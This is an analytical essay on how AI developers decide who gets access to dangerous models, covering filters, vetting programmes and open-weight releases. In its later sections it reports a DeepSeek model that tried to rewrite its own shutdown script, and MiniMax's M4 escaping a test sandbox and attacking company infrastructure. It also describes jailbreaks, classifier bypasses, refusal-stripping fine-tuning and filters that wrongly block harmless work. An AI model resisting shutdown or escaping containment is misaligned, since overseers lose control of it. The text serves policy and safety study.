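Anthropic withheld a model that its policy would have let it release, and OpenAI broadly released one 27 days after announcing that the model might have crossed the highest threshold in its framework. The written criterion still gave OpenAI a reason to warn the public, tighten its security and delay some of its training, and it gave outsiders a definite promise to compare with what the company did. But it did not settle who should get the model. To decide that, a developer also has to write down its estimate of the marginal harm and benefit under each form of access,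 including harms too small to count as catastrophic.

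## Choosing who gets access and with which safeguards

A model that can break into computer networks is useful to a hospital's security team but dangerous if an extortion gang has it. The danger also depends on the kind of access. Someone typing into a chat window can try a handful of attacks a day, while someone who connects software through an API can try thousands. Someone who can train the model further may be able to remove its refusals. A developer therefore has to estimate harm and benefit separately for each group of users and each kind of access.

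Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, argued that companies were making these choices ad hoc, with little evidence and little explanation. OpenAI's framework of the time, for example, mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trusting anyone. They proposed that each developer publish a "Responsible Access Policy" containing at least:

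- tests of what the model can do under each kind of access
- an assessment of each group of users, including their skills, time and resources
- commitments, made in advance, about when the developer will grant or revoke each kind of access for each group

The advance commitments are probably the hardest part for a developer to accept, because they limit what it can do later. They are also the most useful part for everyone else, because a company that builds its defences around a model needs to know what could make the developer cut off its access.

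Kembery and Reed also want developers to publish, with each decision, the circumstances that would change it. If the evidence about a group is unclear, they suggest letting it use the model for a sustained period through a closely monitored API. They warn that too much restriction can delay safety research.

### An access matrix for an imagined model

Kembery and Reed suggest setting out the decisions in a table of user groups and kinds of access. The example below does this for a hypothetical model that finds unknown software flaws and writes exploits about as well as a skilled professional. "Yes" means the evidence supports access, "Trial" means the developer should first test the arrangement on a small scale, and "No" means the likely harm outweighs the benefit.

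| | Chat window | API | Further training through an API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government testers** | Yes. They can check the version the public will use. | Yes, without filters. Measuring the model's full ability takes thousands of automated attempts. | Yes. Retraining may bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss. | Trial. Some research needs the weights, but only a body with security as good as the developer's should hold a copy. |
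| **Vetted auditors and security partners** | Yes, with fewer filters. Named staff can study exploits, and the developer can trace their requests. | Yes, with fewer filters and with logging. Nobody can paste millions of lines of code into a chat window. | Trial. Training on a partner's own code could reveal more flaws but could also weaken refusals. | No. Thieves would have one more target for each partner, and hosted access gives partners most of the benefit. |
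| **Other researchers** | Yes, with standard filters. Most studies of a model's behaviour don't need working exploits. | Yes, with standard filters and an identity check. Experiments need many repeated requests, but so do attempts to copy the model. | Trial. A few approved projects could measure how easily training removes refusals. | No. The group is too large and loosely defined to keep the file private. |
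| **General public** | Yes, once the filters have withstood serious attack. Most people want help with harmless work. | Trial, with low limits on use. An attacker could split an attack into many innocent-looking requests. | No. The developer would not know who was training the model or why. | No. The developer could never withdraw the model or repair its safeguards. |

Allowing further training calls for more caution than its position in the middle of the table suggests. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used the developer's own retraining service to remove a hosted model's safety training. The developer could at least detect such an attempt and close the account.

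The original matrix has no place for safeguards, so several cells above mention filters. This gap is significant because the main access programmes of 2026 differ mostly in their safeguards. For example, a bank's security team and a member of the public may use the same API, but the developer blocks fewer of the bank's requests.

### How filters block or reroute a request

Many abilities of these models are dual-use, meaning they can serve both defense and attack. A defender may want an exploit for a published flaw to check that a repair has worked, and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words. A filter based only on the request cannot reliably distinguish the defender from the criminal.

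Anthropic built its filters for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, around classifiers. These are separate AI systems that look for misuse and for attempts to get around the safeguards. As Anthropic described the system at launch, a request goes through the following steps:

1. The classifiers check the request for signs of cyberattack, dangerous biology or chemistry, or distillation, which means using a model's answers to train an imitation of it.
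2. If they find nothing, Fable 5 answers.
3. If they flag the request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model is easier on users than refusing them, because a student whose harmless question triggers the filter still gets an answer. But an attacker also gets whatever help the weaker model will give, so rerouting is only as safe as that model and its safeguards.

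OpenAI used a different sequence for its GPT-5.6 models, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. A fast classifier scans every conversation. In the two more capable models, Sol and Terra, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If this classifier detects a problem, it pauses the answer while a separate reasoning model decides whether to release it. A user's behaviour can also trigger an automated review of their other conversations, and sometimes a manual review that ends in a ban. Reviewing an account can expose an attack split into harmless-looking pieces.

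#### How often filters fail

A filter can miss misuse or block harmless work, and making it stricter generally reduces one error at the expense of the other.

The published results on missed misuse come mostly from tests. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques. A programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses produced no universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of request) in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use them widely.

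The US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June. Before restoring the model, Anthropic trained a new classifier against one reported bypass. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Redeploying Fable 5*. This figure covers only a known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks unreported ones.

Anthropic's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. That figure includes justified interventions, so the share of sessions in which they mistakenly flagged harmless work must have been lower. But the effect varied widely between users. A novelist might never notice the filter, while a biologist could lose the stronger model for much of a working day, because Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

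Anthropic chose strict settings so that it could release the model sooner, and it has since made some safeguards less restrictive and others more so. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after Anthropic changed those safeguards in August, biology-related rerouting fell by about 85% in its tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quotes Anthropic's admission that the new cyber classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

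Users can find such errors hard to predict. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding tool for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The request triggered the cyber filter. This happened in April, under an earlier set of safeguards.

Anthropic also added safeguards to Fable 5 for requests related to developing frontier language models, because it worries about speeding up AI development. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic was entitled to filter cyber and biology requests, though the filters can frustrate users. But it treats the restriction on model development requests as the damaging part of the release. Anthropic competes with some of the people this restriction would hinder, so it should have to show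 stronger evidence of danger for it than for other restrictions.

### OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity

Filters have to be strict when a developer knows nothing about the user. Trusted access programmes relax them for people the developer has vetted. In February, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and by May it offered three levels of access.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how three levels of access differ. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in web software. The default GPT-5.5 refuses and offers harmless alternatives, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but declines to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, builds the attack and demonstrates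 it on a test service, although the request contains no proof that the user is entitled to attack the website. At this level, OpenAI depends on choosing the right users and noticing any mistakes in that choice.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking repairs. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced work, including ways to bypass a login or gain extra privileges on a computer.

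| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, under Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but not the refusals that OpenAI had trained into it, so the model still refused nearly all of the advanced requests. OpenAI had to train a separate model for the Red tier. The test left out the everyday defensive work for which OpenAI designed Blue, so the small difference between the first two rows doesn't mean that Blue is useless. Still, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models.

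An individual can apply only for Blue. Under the rules OpenAI published in late 2026, the process works as follows:

1. The applicant takes out an eligible paid plan, turns on the strictest account security and registers a physical security key.
2. The applicant verifies their identity and must be at least 18.
3. OpenAI reviews the application. It considers the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.
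4. After approval, the user has to switch Daybreak on, because the normal safeguards apply by default.

Organisations can apply for either tier. They may have to describe their security capabilities, the work they want to do and the workspace they will use. An administrator then decides which employees or projects get access. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass access on to customers. A purchase or contract does not guarantee approval, and some regions have no access to Daybreak.

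Approval for Blue, the entry tier, doesn't automatically bring reduced refusals on OpenAI's best models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra unless the user has Red. Access to the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and the organisation must list in advance the network addresses it will connect from.

OpenAI monitors use, and some filters remain active even in Red. An individual who turns off the required account security or no longer has a registered key can lose access. Even after fixing the problem, they have to verify their identity and apply again, and a defender in the middle of an incident would need a faster remedy. Support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed access from some individual Blue users because of a technical error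 in its verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of success.

Vetting users does not protect against mistakes by the model. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry a risk of misaligned behaviour, in which they act against their users' or developers' intentions. It therefore encourages customers to use a mode that checks certain actions before the model carries them out, and to keep the model away from sensitive systems.

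### GPT-Rosalind and access for biologists

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for the life sciences. OpenAI at first offered it only to vetted business customers in the United States, such as Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. A model's advice in biology can lead to physical laboratory work, so OpenAI asks about the institution as well as the person.

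On its *Request access* form, OpenAI says it looks for organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. They must have procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. They must also limit access to people with an approved need and be able to revoke it promptly. The person who submits the form goes through a government ID check and provides basic information about the business.

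OpenAI now has two access tiers for approved organisations, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery covers everyday tasks such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research covers more advanced work and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. An organisation needs another review to move from Discovery to Research. After approval, a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms and authorise activation. The organisation may use the models only for internal work.

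OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though Discovery is the less powerful tier. This makes sense if closer monitoring can partly compensate for less vetting. Still, a mistake in vetting matters most in the Research tier, where monitoring is lighter. OpenAI also doesn't explain in its form or help page when it would withdraw an organisation's approval, although Kembery and Reed asked for that kind of commitment.

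Vetted organisations whose biologists don't need the specialised model can instead apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to use OpenAI's general models for biology.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted users can use Claude Mythos, which has some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic introduced the pair in June 2026, about two months after it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. It released new versions in September and November.

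This design is appealing because most people lose very little. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page, attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. Anthropic can also lift the safeguards one field at a time. At the June launch, it planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters. A vaccine researcher doesn't need exploits, so there is little reason to take the additional risk of removing the cyber filters.

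Only the filters separate the public version from the restricted one, so if somebody finds a reliable way past them, every Fable user potentially has access to Mythos. Withholding a model altogether avoids this risk.

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted release for defensive security work. Since October, other security professionals have been able to apply through its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers.

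| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids |
| **What it unlocks** | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Exploit development and authorised attacks | The most dangerous techniques |
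| **Evidence** | Identity or business verification, description of the work | Also proof of relevant work, and background checks on staff | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team access blocks |
| **Users** | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

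An individual needs an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team access, an established testing firm can submit one of several kinds of proof, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry, over a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile.

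Every access tier prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and some other uses. Anthropic normally keeps users' data so that it can look for misuse, and requires that people be able to review what its automated systems flag. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. A few organisations are exempt from retention, perhaps for good privacy reasons, but this leaves Anthropic with less evidence if something goes wrong.

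Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation goes over its limit of Red Team or Specialized users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. A rejected applicant can keep any lower tier that Anthropic has approved and can apply again after seven days.

Compared with the situation Kembery and Reed criticised in 2024, both companies now tell applicants much more about who qualifies and what evidence to bring, but they still promise little about their own conduct.

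### What vetting can achieve

Even an accurate check makes many mistakes when almost all the applicants are honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. The check catches 9 of the 10 malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 5% of the others, or about 500 honest people.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 10 | 9,990 |
| Approved | 1 | about 9,490 |
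| Rejected | 9 | about 500 |

The check admits one attacker and rejects about 500 legitimate users. Fewer than 2% of the people it rejects are malicious, so a rejection is very weak evidence of bad intent, and a developer should not close someone's ordinary account because of it.

Suppose the developer offers an appeal with a closer look at the evidence, and reviewers reinstate 450 of the legitimate users but also let in one more attacker. In the invented cyber example used earlier to weigh forms of release, the model raised an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points and a successful attack cost $20 million, so the additional attacker adds $2 million of expected harm. The appeal prevents more harm than it adds if the 450 defenders prevent an average of more than about $4,400 of losses each. If rare disasters raise the average cost of a successful attack to $70 million, that threshold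 rises to about $15,600. A team that protects a hospital network could easily meet it, while a hobbyist might not. This is a reason to start by reviewing the applicants who protect many people.

The simple calculation does not account for attackers who apply repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who applied seven times would have a 52% chance of getting in at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since the same forged passport will probably fail again. A developer that lets people reapply should still compare new applications with earlier ones.

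Attackers can also steal an approved account. If they took over 1 in 1,000 of the approved accounts in a year, they would gain nine or ten, far more than the one the check let through. At that rate, better account security would do more good than stricter vetting. This helps explain why OpenAI requires individuals to have physical keys, and why Anthropic has required organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days and is ending their use in the programme.

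### Who has to wait

Restricted access tends to favour organisations that already have money, staff and connections. Anthropic chose the first Mythos partners itself. GPT-Rosalind went first to American businesses, and the US government approved the first 20 or so organisations to get GPT-5.6. A small hospital, a university abroad or another country's security agency may face the same attackers without access to the same tools.

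Some of this inequality follows from the criteria. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which a large security company can show more easily than a town's water utility. Individuals cannot apply for the highest tiers at either company, which excludes independent researchers who look for serious flaws. OpenAI has a GPT-Rosalind plan for academic laboratories, but only at US universities. Anthropic says in an October version of its programme rules that it also considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but an applicant cannot change which country it is in.

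One reply is that giving early access to the companies that maintain common software also protects everyone who installs their updates, including people without access. This is a much less convincing reason to give access to a bank that uses the model only on its own systems, and the updates don't help a hospital that runs old or custom software.

The companies also reply that they are widening access. When OpenAI introduced a more permissive cyber model in April, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) also reported that the model would go first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. A developer with limited access to give is still choosing who benefits. Anthropic has partly answered the complaint by extending Project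 Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries and letting individuals apply for Defense access on a paid plan.

Small defenders may get help through an intermediary. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that its partners, including Accenture, IBM and Cisco, can build its cyber models into products and services for their own customers. Anthropic approves similar services, in which a security firm's staff use the model and the customer receives only the finished work. These arrangements could reach many organisations that could never pass vetting or use the model well. They also make those organisations dependent on large suppliers, who can charge for access that their customers cannot get directly.

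Both companies also subsidise some defenders. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promises $35 million in Anthropic credits for open-source security. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes OpenAI's sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind for developers of tools against biological threats. Credits make a model cheaper to use, but for volunteers who maintain software, the bigger constraint may be time.

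None of these replies addresses the objection that private companies, sometimes together with one government, decide who counts as trustworthy. Toh and Jain propose that regulators set the tiers, with an international standards body publishing the criteria, the evidence required and the conditions of access. That would make the rules less dependent on any one company. But national bodies may favour their own countries' institutions, and governments that distrust each other would still have to agree on who may have a tool for breaking into computers.

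Developers could answer part of the objection without waiting for such a body. They could publish how many applicants they approve and reject and how long decisions take, broken down by country and by the type and size of organisation. They could also give rejected applicants a reason and a person to appeal to, unless the explanation would help attackers. Outsiders could then see whether small and foreign defenders wait longer because they pose more risk or because large customers come first.

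## Deciding whether to publish the model's weights

A developer needs stronger evidence of safety to publish a model's weights than to offer hosted access to it, because account checks, filters and access tiers do not apply to copies that people download.

### What the developer gives up

A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can delete them from its page, but people who downloaded them keep their copies and can share them. If the developer later discovers a jailbreak, it can train a better version and ask people to switch, but anyone with a copy of the old version can keep using it.

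Users can also remove the refusals the developer trained into the model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to Meta's chat models with one graphics processor and less than $200 per model. Their version of the largest model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two test sets.

Filters that run on the developer's servers don't come with the weights. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI published an evaluation of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them.

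The developer also has no accounts to review, so it learns of misuse only from victims, researchers or the press.

Pre-release tests also go out of date. Users can train the model on new data or connect it to better tools, so it may become more dangerous years later. With a hosted model, the developer could repeat the tests and change the terms of access.

Hardware limits some of this misuse. The largest open-weight models of 2026 have about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 3 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. An attacker would need to rent servers or use a company that hosts the model, and that company might notice the misuse, though it has no duty to the developer to look for it.

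### What outsiders gain

Some benefits of open weights are hard to get any other way. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, by Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), lists more than a dozen reasons for openness, including reproducible research, independent audits, cheaper public procurement and less dependence on one supplier.

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal activity, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. A hosted model can change or disappear during a study. Published weights also let regulators test a model without asking the company for permission.

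An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can also keep its data there. A hospital could analyse patient records without sending them to a company abroad. This protects the hospital's patients but not the people whose personal information was in the training data. Basdevant and colleagues point out that there is no simple way to remove a piece of information from a trained model.

Open weights tend to lower prices because many companies can host the same model. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) describes the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as competing with OpenAI and Anthropic and offering cheaper models that customers can adapt and run themselves. The hardware is still expensive, so organisations that can already afford servers gain the most independence.

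Having a copy of a model's weights matters most when the supplier can no longer provide the model. When the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, customers had no copy to fall back on. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after introducing its model Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot therefore also had a commercial reason to publish the weights. Krywko explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that other companies could then supply the hardware and spread the model well beyond Moonshot's own servers.

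A developer that withholds the weights could still provide some of these benefits in other ways. It could give researchers access to the model's internal activity on its own servers, and it could lower its prices. It could promise not to keep customers' data, though they would have to trust the promise. But customers would still depend on the developer as long as it kept the only copy of the weights.

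### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried a compromise with LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, which it announced on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, companies, government bodies and civil society groups could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that did not allow commercial use.

About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders also send pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies and continued to approve researchers, but it could not get the files back.

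People outside Meta quickly built on the model. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600 and called the result Alpaca. They soon closed their public demonstration because of hosting costs and because their filters were weak. Some of this work would have happened without the leak, since approved researchers also had the weights.

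In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before the release. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses.

The LLaMA leak caused no known catastrophe, but LLaMA was much less capable than today's models, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if a dangerous model leaked. The leak is better evidence about whether gated downloads keep weights private. Suppose each approved person has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with 20 recipients and over 99% with 1,000. A developer that sends weights to hundreds of people should therefore decide as if it were publishing them to everyone.

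### Training a model towards harm before release

After GPT-2, OpenAI published no weights for a new language model until August 2025, when it released two models called gpt-oss. It had planned to release them in July but delayed them to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

The tests addressed a weakness of ordinary evaluations, which measure the model as the developer built it. An attacker would use an altered version. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI created such a version of the larger model itself and measured how dangerous it was. They call the method malicious fine-tuning, and it has three steps:

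1. They trained the model to comply with harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what it could do.
2. They trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, it practised on tasks related to creating threats and could browse the web. For cybersecurity, it practised on hacking exercises in which it could write and run code.
3. They ran OpenAI's risk tests on the altered models and compared the scores with those of OpenAI's hosted model o3 and of leading open-weight models from other companies.

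The altered models scored below o3 overall. OpenAI had already judged that o3 did not reach the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework in either field, so it concluded that gpt-oss would not reach it either, even after an attacker's training. The altered gpt-oss may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but on most of the biology tests at least one of them came near its score without any special training. Those models might also have improved with the same training, which makes the result more reassuring.

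Three groups of outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. The results then contributed to its decision to publish.

The method has several limits. OpenAI has excellent training tools, but it worked for a limited time, and someone may later find better data or techniques. The scores therefore estimate the worst case but cannot set an upper bound on it. The tests also measured what the model could do by itself, and no uplift trial measured how much it would help a person. They covered only two fields, so they could not show, for example, whether gpt-oss would make fraud easier.

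The conclusion also depended on gpt-oss being weaker than a model that OpenAI already considered acceptable. A developer whose open-weight candidate is the most capable model available cannot make that comparison. It can still use the method but has to judge the result against an absolute standard of harm.

### The dispute over the most capable models

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that developers should not publish the weights of models that could contribute to extreme harm, at least at first. They expected some models to be this capable in the near future, though they accepted that open release had been good for most software and most AI models.

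Seger and colleagues devote much of their case to the comparison with open-source software. When a program's code is public, many people can find its flaws, and a fix usually works for everyone who installs it. A dangerous ability in an AI model is much harder to fix, and a person who wants to use that ability will not install the fix. They suggest that developers pursue the benefits of openness in other ways, such as access for researchers, independent audits and wider participation in decisions about the model.

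The strongest objection to these substitutes for publishing the weights is that they leave the developer in charge. The developer chooses which researchers get access and can end the arrangement, and customers still depend on it. Withholding the weights may also prevent little harm if another company publishes a similar model, so the case for withholding them depends on how much risk publishing them would add.

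Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) start from marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They propose six questions for anyone who thinks that open weights create a risk:

- What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
- How large is the risk without open models?
- What defences already exist?
- What evidence is there that open models add to the risk?
- How easily could society defend itself against the addition?
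- Which assumptions and uncertainties affect the answer?

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of the questions needed to assess the risk added by open models, and that research on cyberattacks and biological weapons was too thin to establish that risk. In its own examples, the paper judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but a considerable amount in the creation of fake sexual images of real people.

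These questions help us avoid blaming open models for harms that a search engine would make just as easy. One objection is that a lack of evidence of harm is less reassuring when the decision is permanent. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence of safety before publishing the weights, even if critics cannot yet prove the danger.

The answers also change as models improve. The judgement about software flaws dates from 2024, and applying the six questions to a downloadable model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview would probably lead to a different answer. Kapoor and Seger disagree less than the public argument suggests, since Kapoor and colleagues mainly assessed the models of the time and Seger and colleagues mainly worried about later ones.

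### What Chinese developers decided in 2026

By 2026, many of the most capable open-weight models came from China. That autumn, several of their developers began to alter models before publishing them, or to set conditions for publication.

Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced on 24 October, but retained general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot stated that it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard appears to allow the release of a model that is better at hacking than every earlier open-weight model, as long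 as some closed model is better still.

Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4 in November. According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), the company left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, and trained the model to find and repair software flaws. Its safety staff found no sign of increased risk in hacking or biology. Tencent planned to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests. Defence and attack are hard to separate here, because an attacker also has to start by finding a flaw.

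Some evidence suggests that filtering a model's training data gives longer-lasting protection than training the model to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained fairly small models on data without biological threat information. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, including training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. But they could still use such information if someone supplied it in a request. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology, because it draws on the general programming skill that developers want to keep. Moonshot's two scores compare the models before anyone retrains them. To learn how long the protection lasts, a developer would have to put the filtered model through malicious fine-tuning like OpenAI's.

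MiniMax went further with its model M4, which had broken published encryption schemes, escaped from a secured test environment and attacked the company's own infrastructure in the company's tests. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and planned to offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. For a downloadable model, this works only if the public weights lack those abilities, because someone can retrain a model that merely refuses to use them.

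#### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published the most detailed rules on 3 December. It remains committed to open weights but now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. It assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It assigns the model a tier in each area, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes.

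| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Analysis against "red lines" (limits on acceptable danger), measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | As for L2, and a written record showing a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

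The separate tiers are sensible because a model with average scores overall could still be the best in the world at one dangerous task. DeepSeek also commits to testing models without the filters on its servers. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek must consider a staged release for L2 models and prioritize safeguards that still work after publication. 程 also reports that DeepSeek will record both how much a model adds to a risk and how much it contributes to the accumulated risk, which addresses a common weakness of marginal reasoning.

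L1 still has that weakness. Its limit is the strongest open-weight model available, so the limit rises whenever any company publishes a more dangerous one. If a careless developer published a model past a red line, DeepSeek could release slightly weaker models without comparing them with the red lines.

A test without filters is also easier to pass than OpenAI's test for gpt-oss. It removes only the protections around the model, while an attacker can also remove the trained refusals and teach the model new skills. DeepSeek would learn more by testing a version it had trained to cause harm.

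The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues argue in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) that deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement, and that a developer's safety team or managers should not make the moral judgement alone. This applies especially to open weights, because publishing them may harm people who never chose to use the model, and it cannot be undone.

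Outsiders will also find it hard to check the committee's work. DeepSeek promises to summarise its results and reasons when it releases a model, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. The Chinese news site Guancha reported on 4 December, in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, though users had saved copies.

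Chinese developers filtered models, restricted some abilities and postponed the release of weights because of risk. None of the four had announced that it would permanently withhold a model's weights because of a test result, and it is not yet clear whether DeepSeek's rules will lead it to do so.

### Hosted access first, weights later

A developer that wants to publish but is unsure of the risk can host the model first. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, it can then withdraw the model after the first stage. The sequence could work as follows:

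1. Before opening access, the developer writes down which findings would make it keep the weights private.
2. It hosts the model with filters and records what people try to misuse it for, including the attempts that the filters block.
3. Meanwhile, its own staff train a copy towards harm under strict security, and outside testers examine the model without filters.
4. It compares the results with the models that people can download on the day of the decision. It then publishes the weights, removes a dangerous ability and tests again, or continues to offer only hosted access.

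The third step is essential because a hosted period without serious incidents is weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish. People who plan serious misuse have good reason to wait for a copy that nobody monitors. The hosted period is more useful for revealing abilities that the developer missed and harmful behaviour that appears only in long, real tasks.

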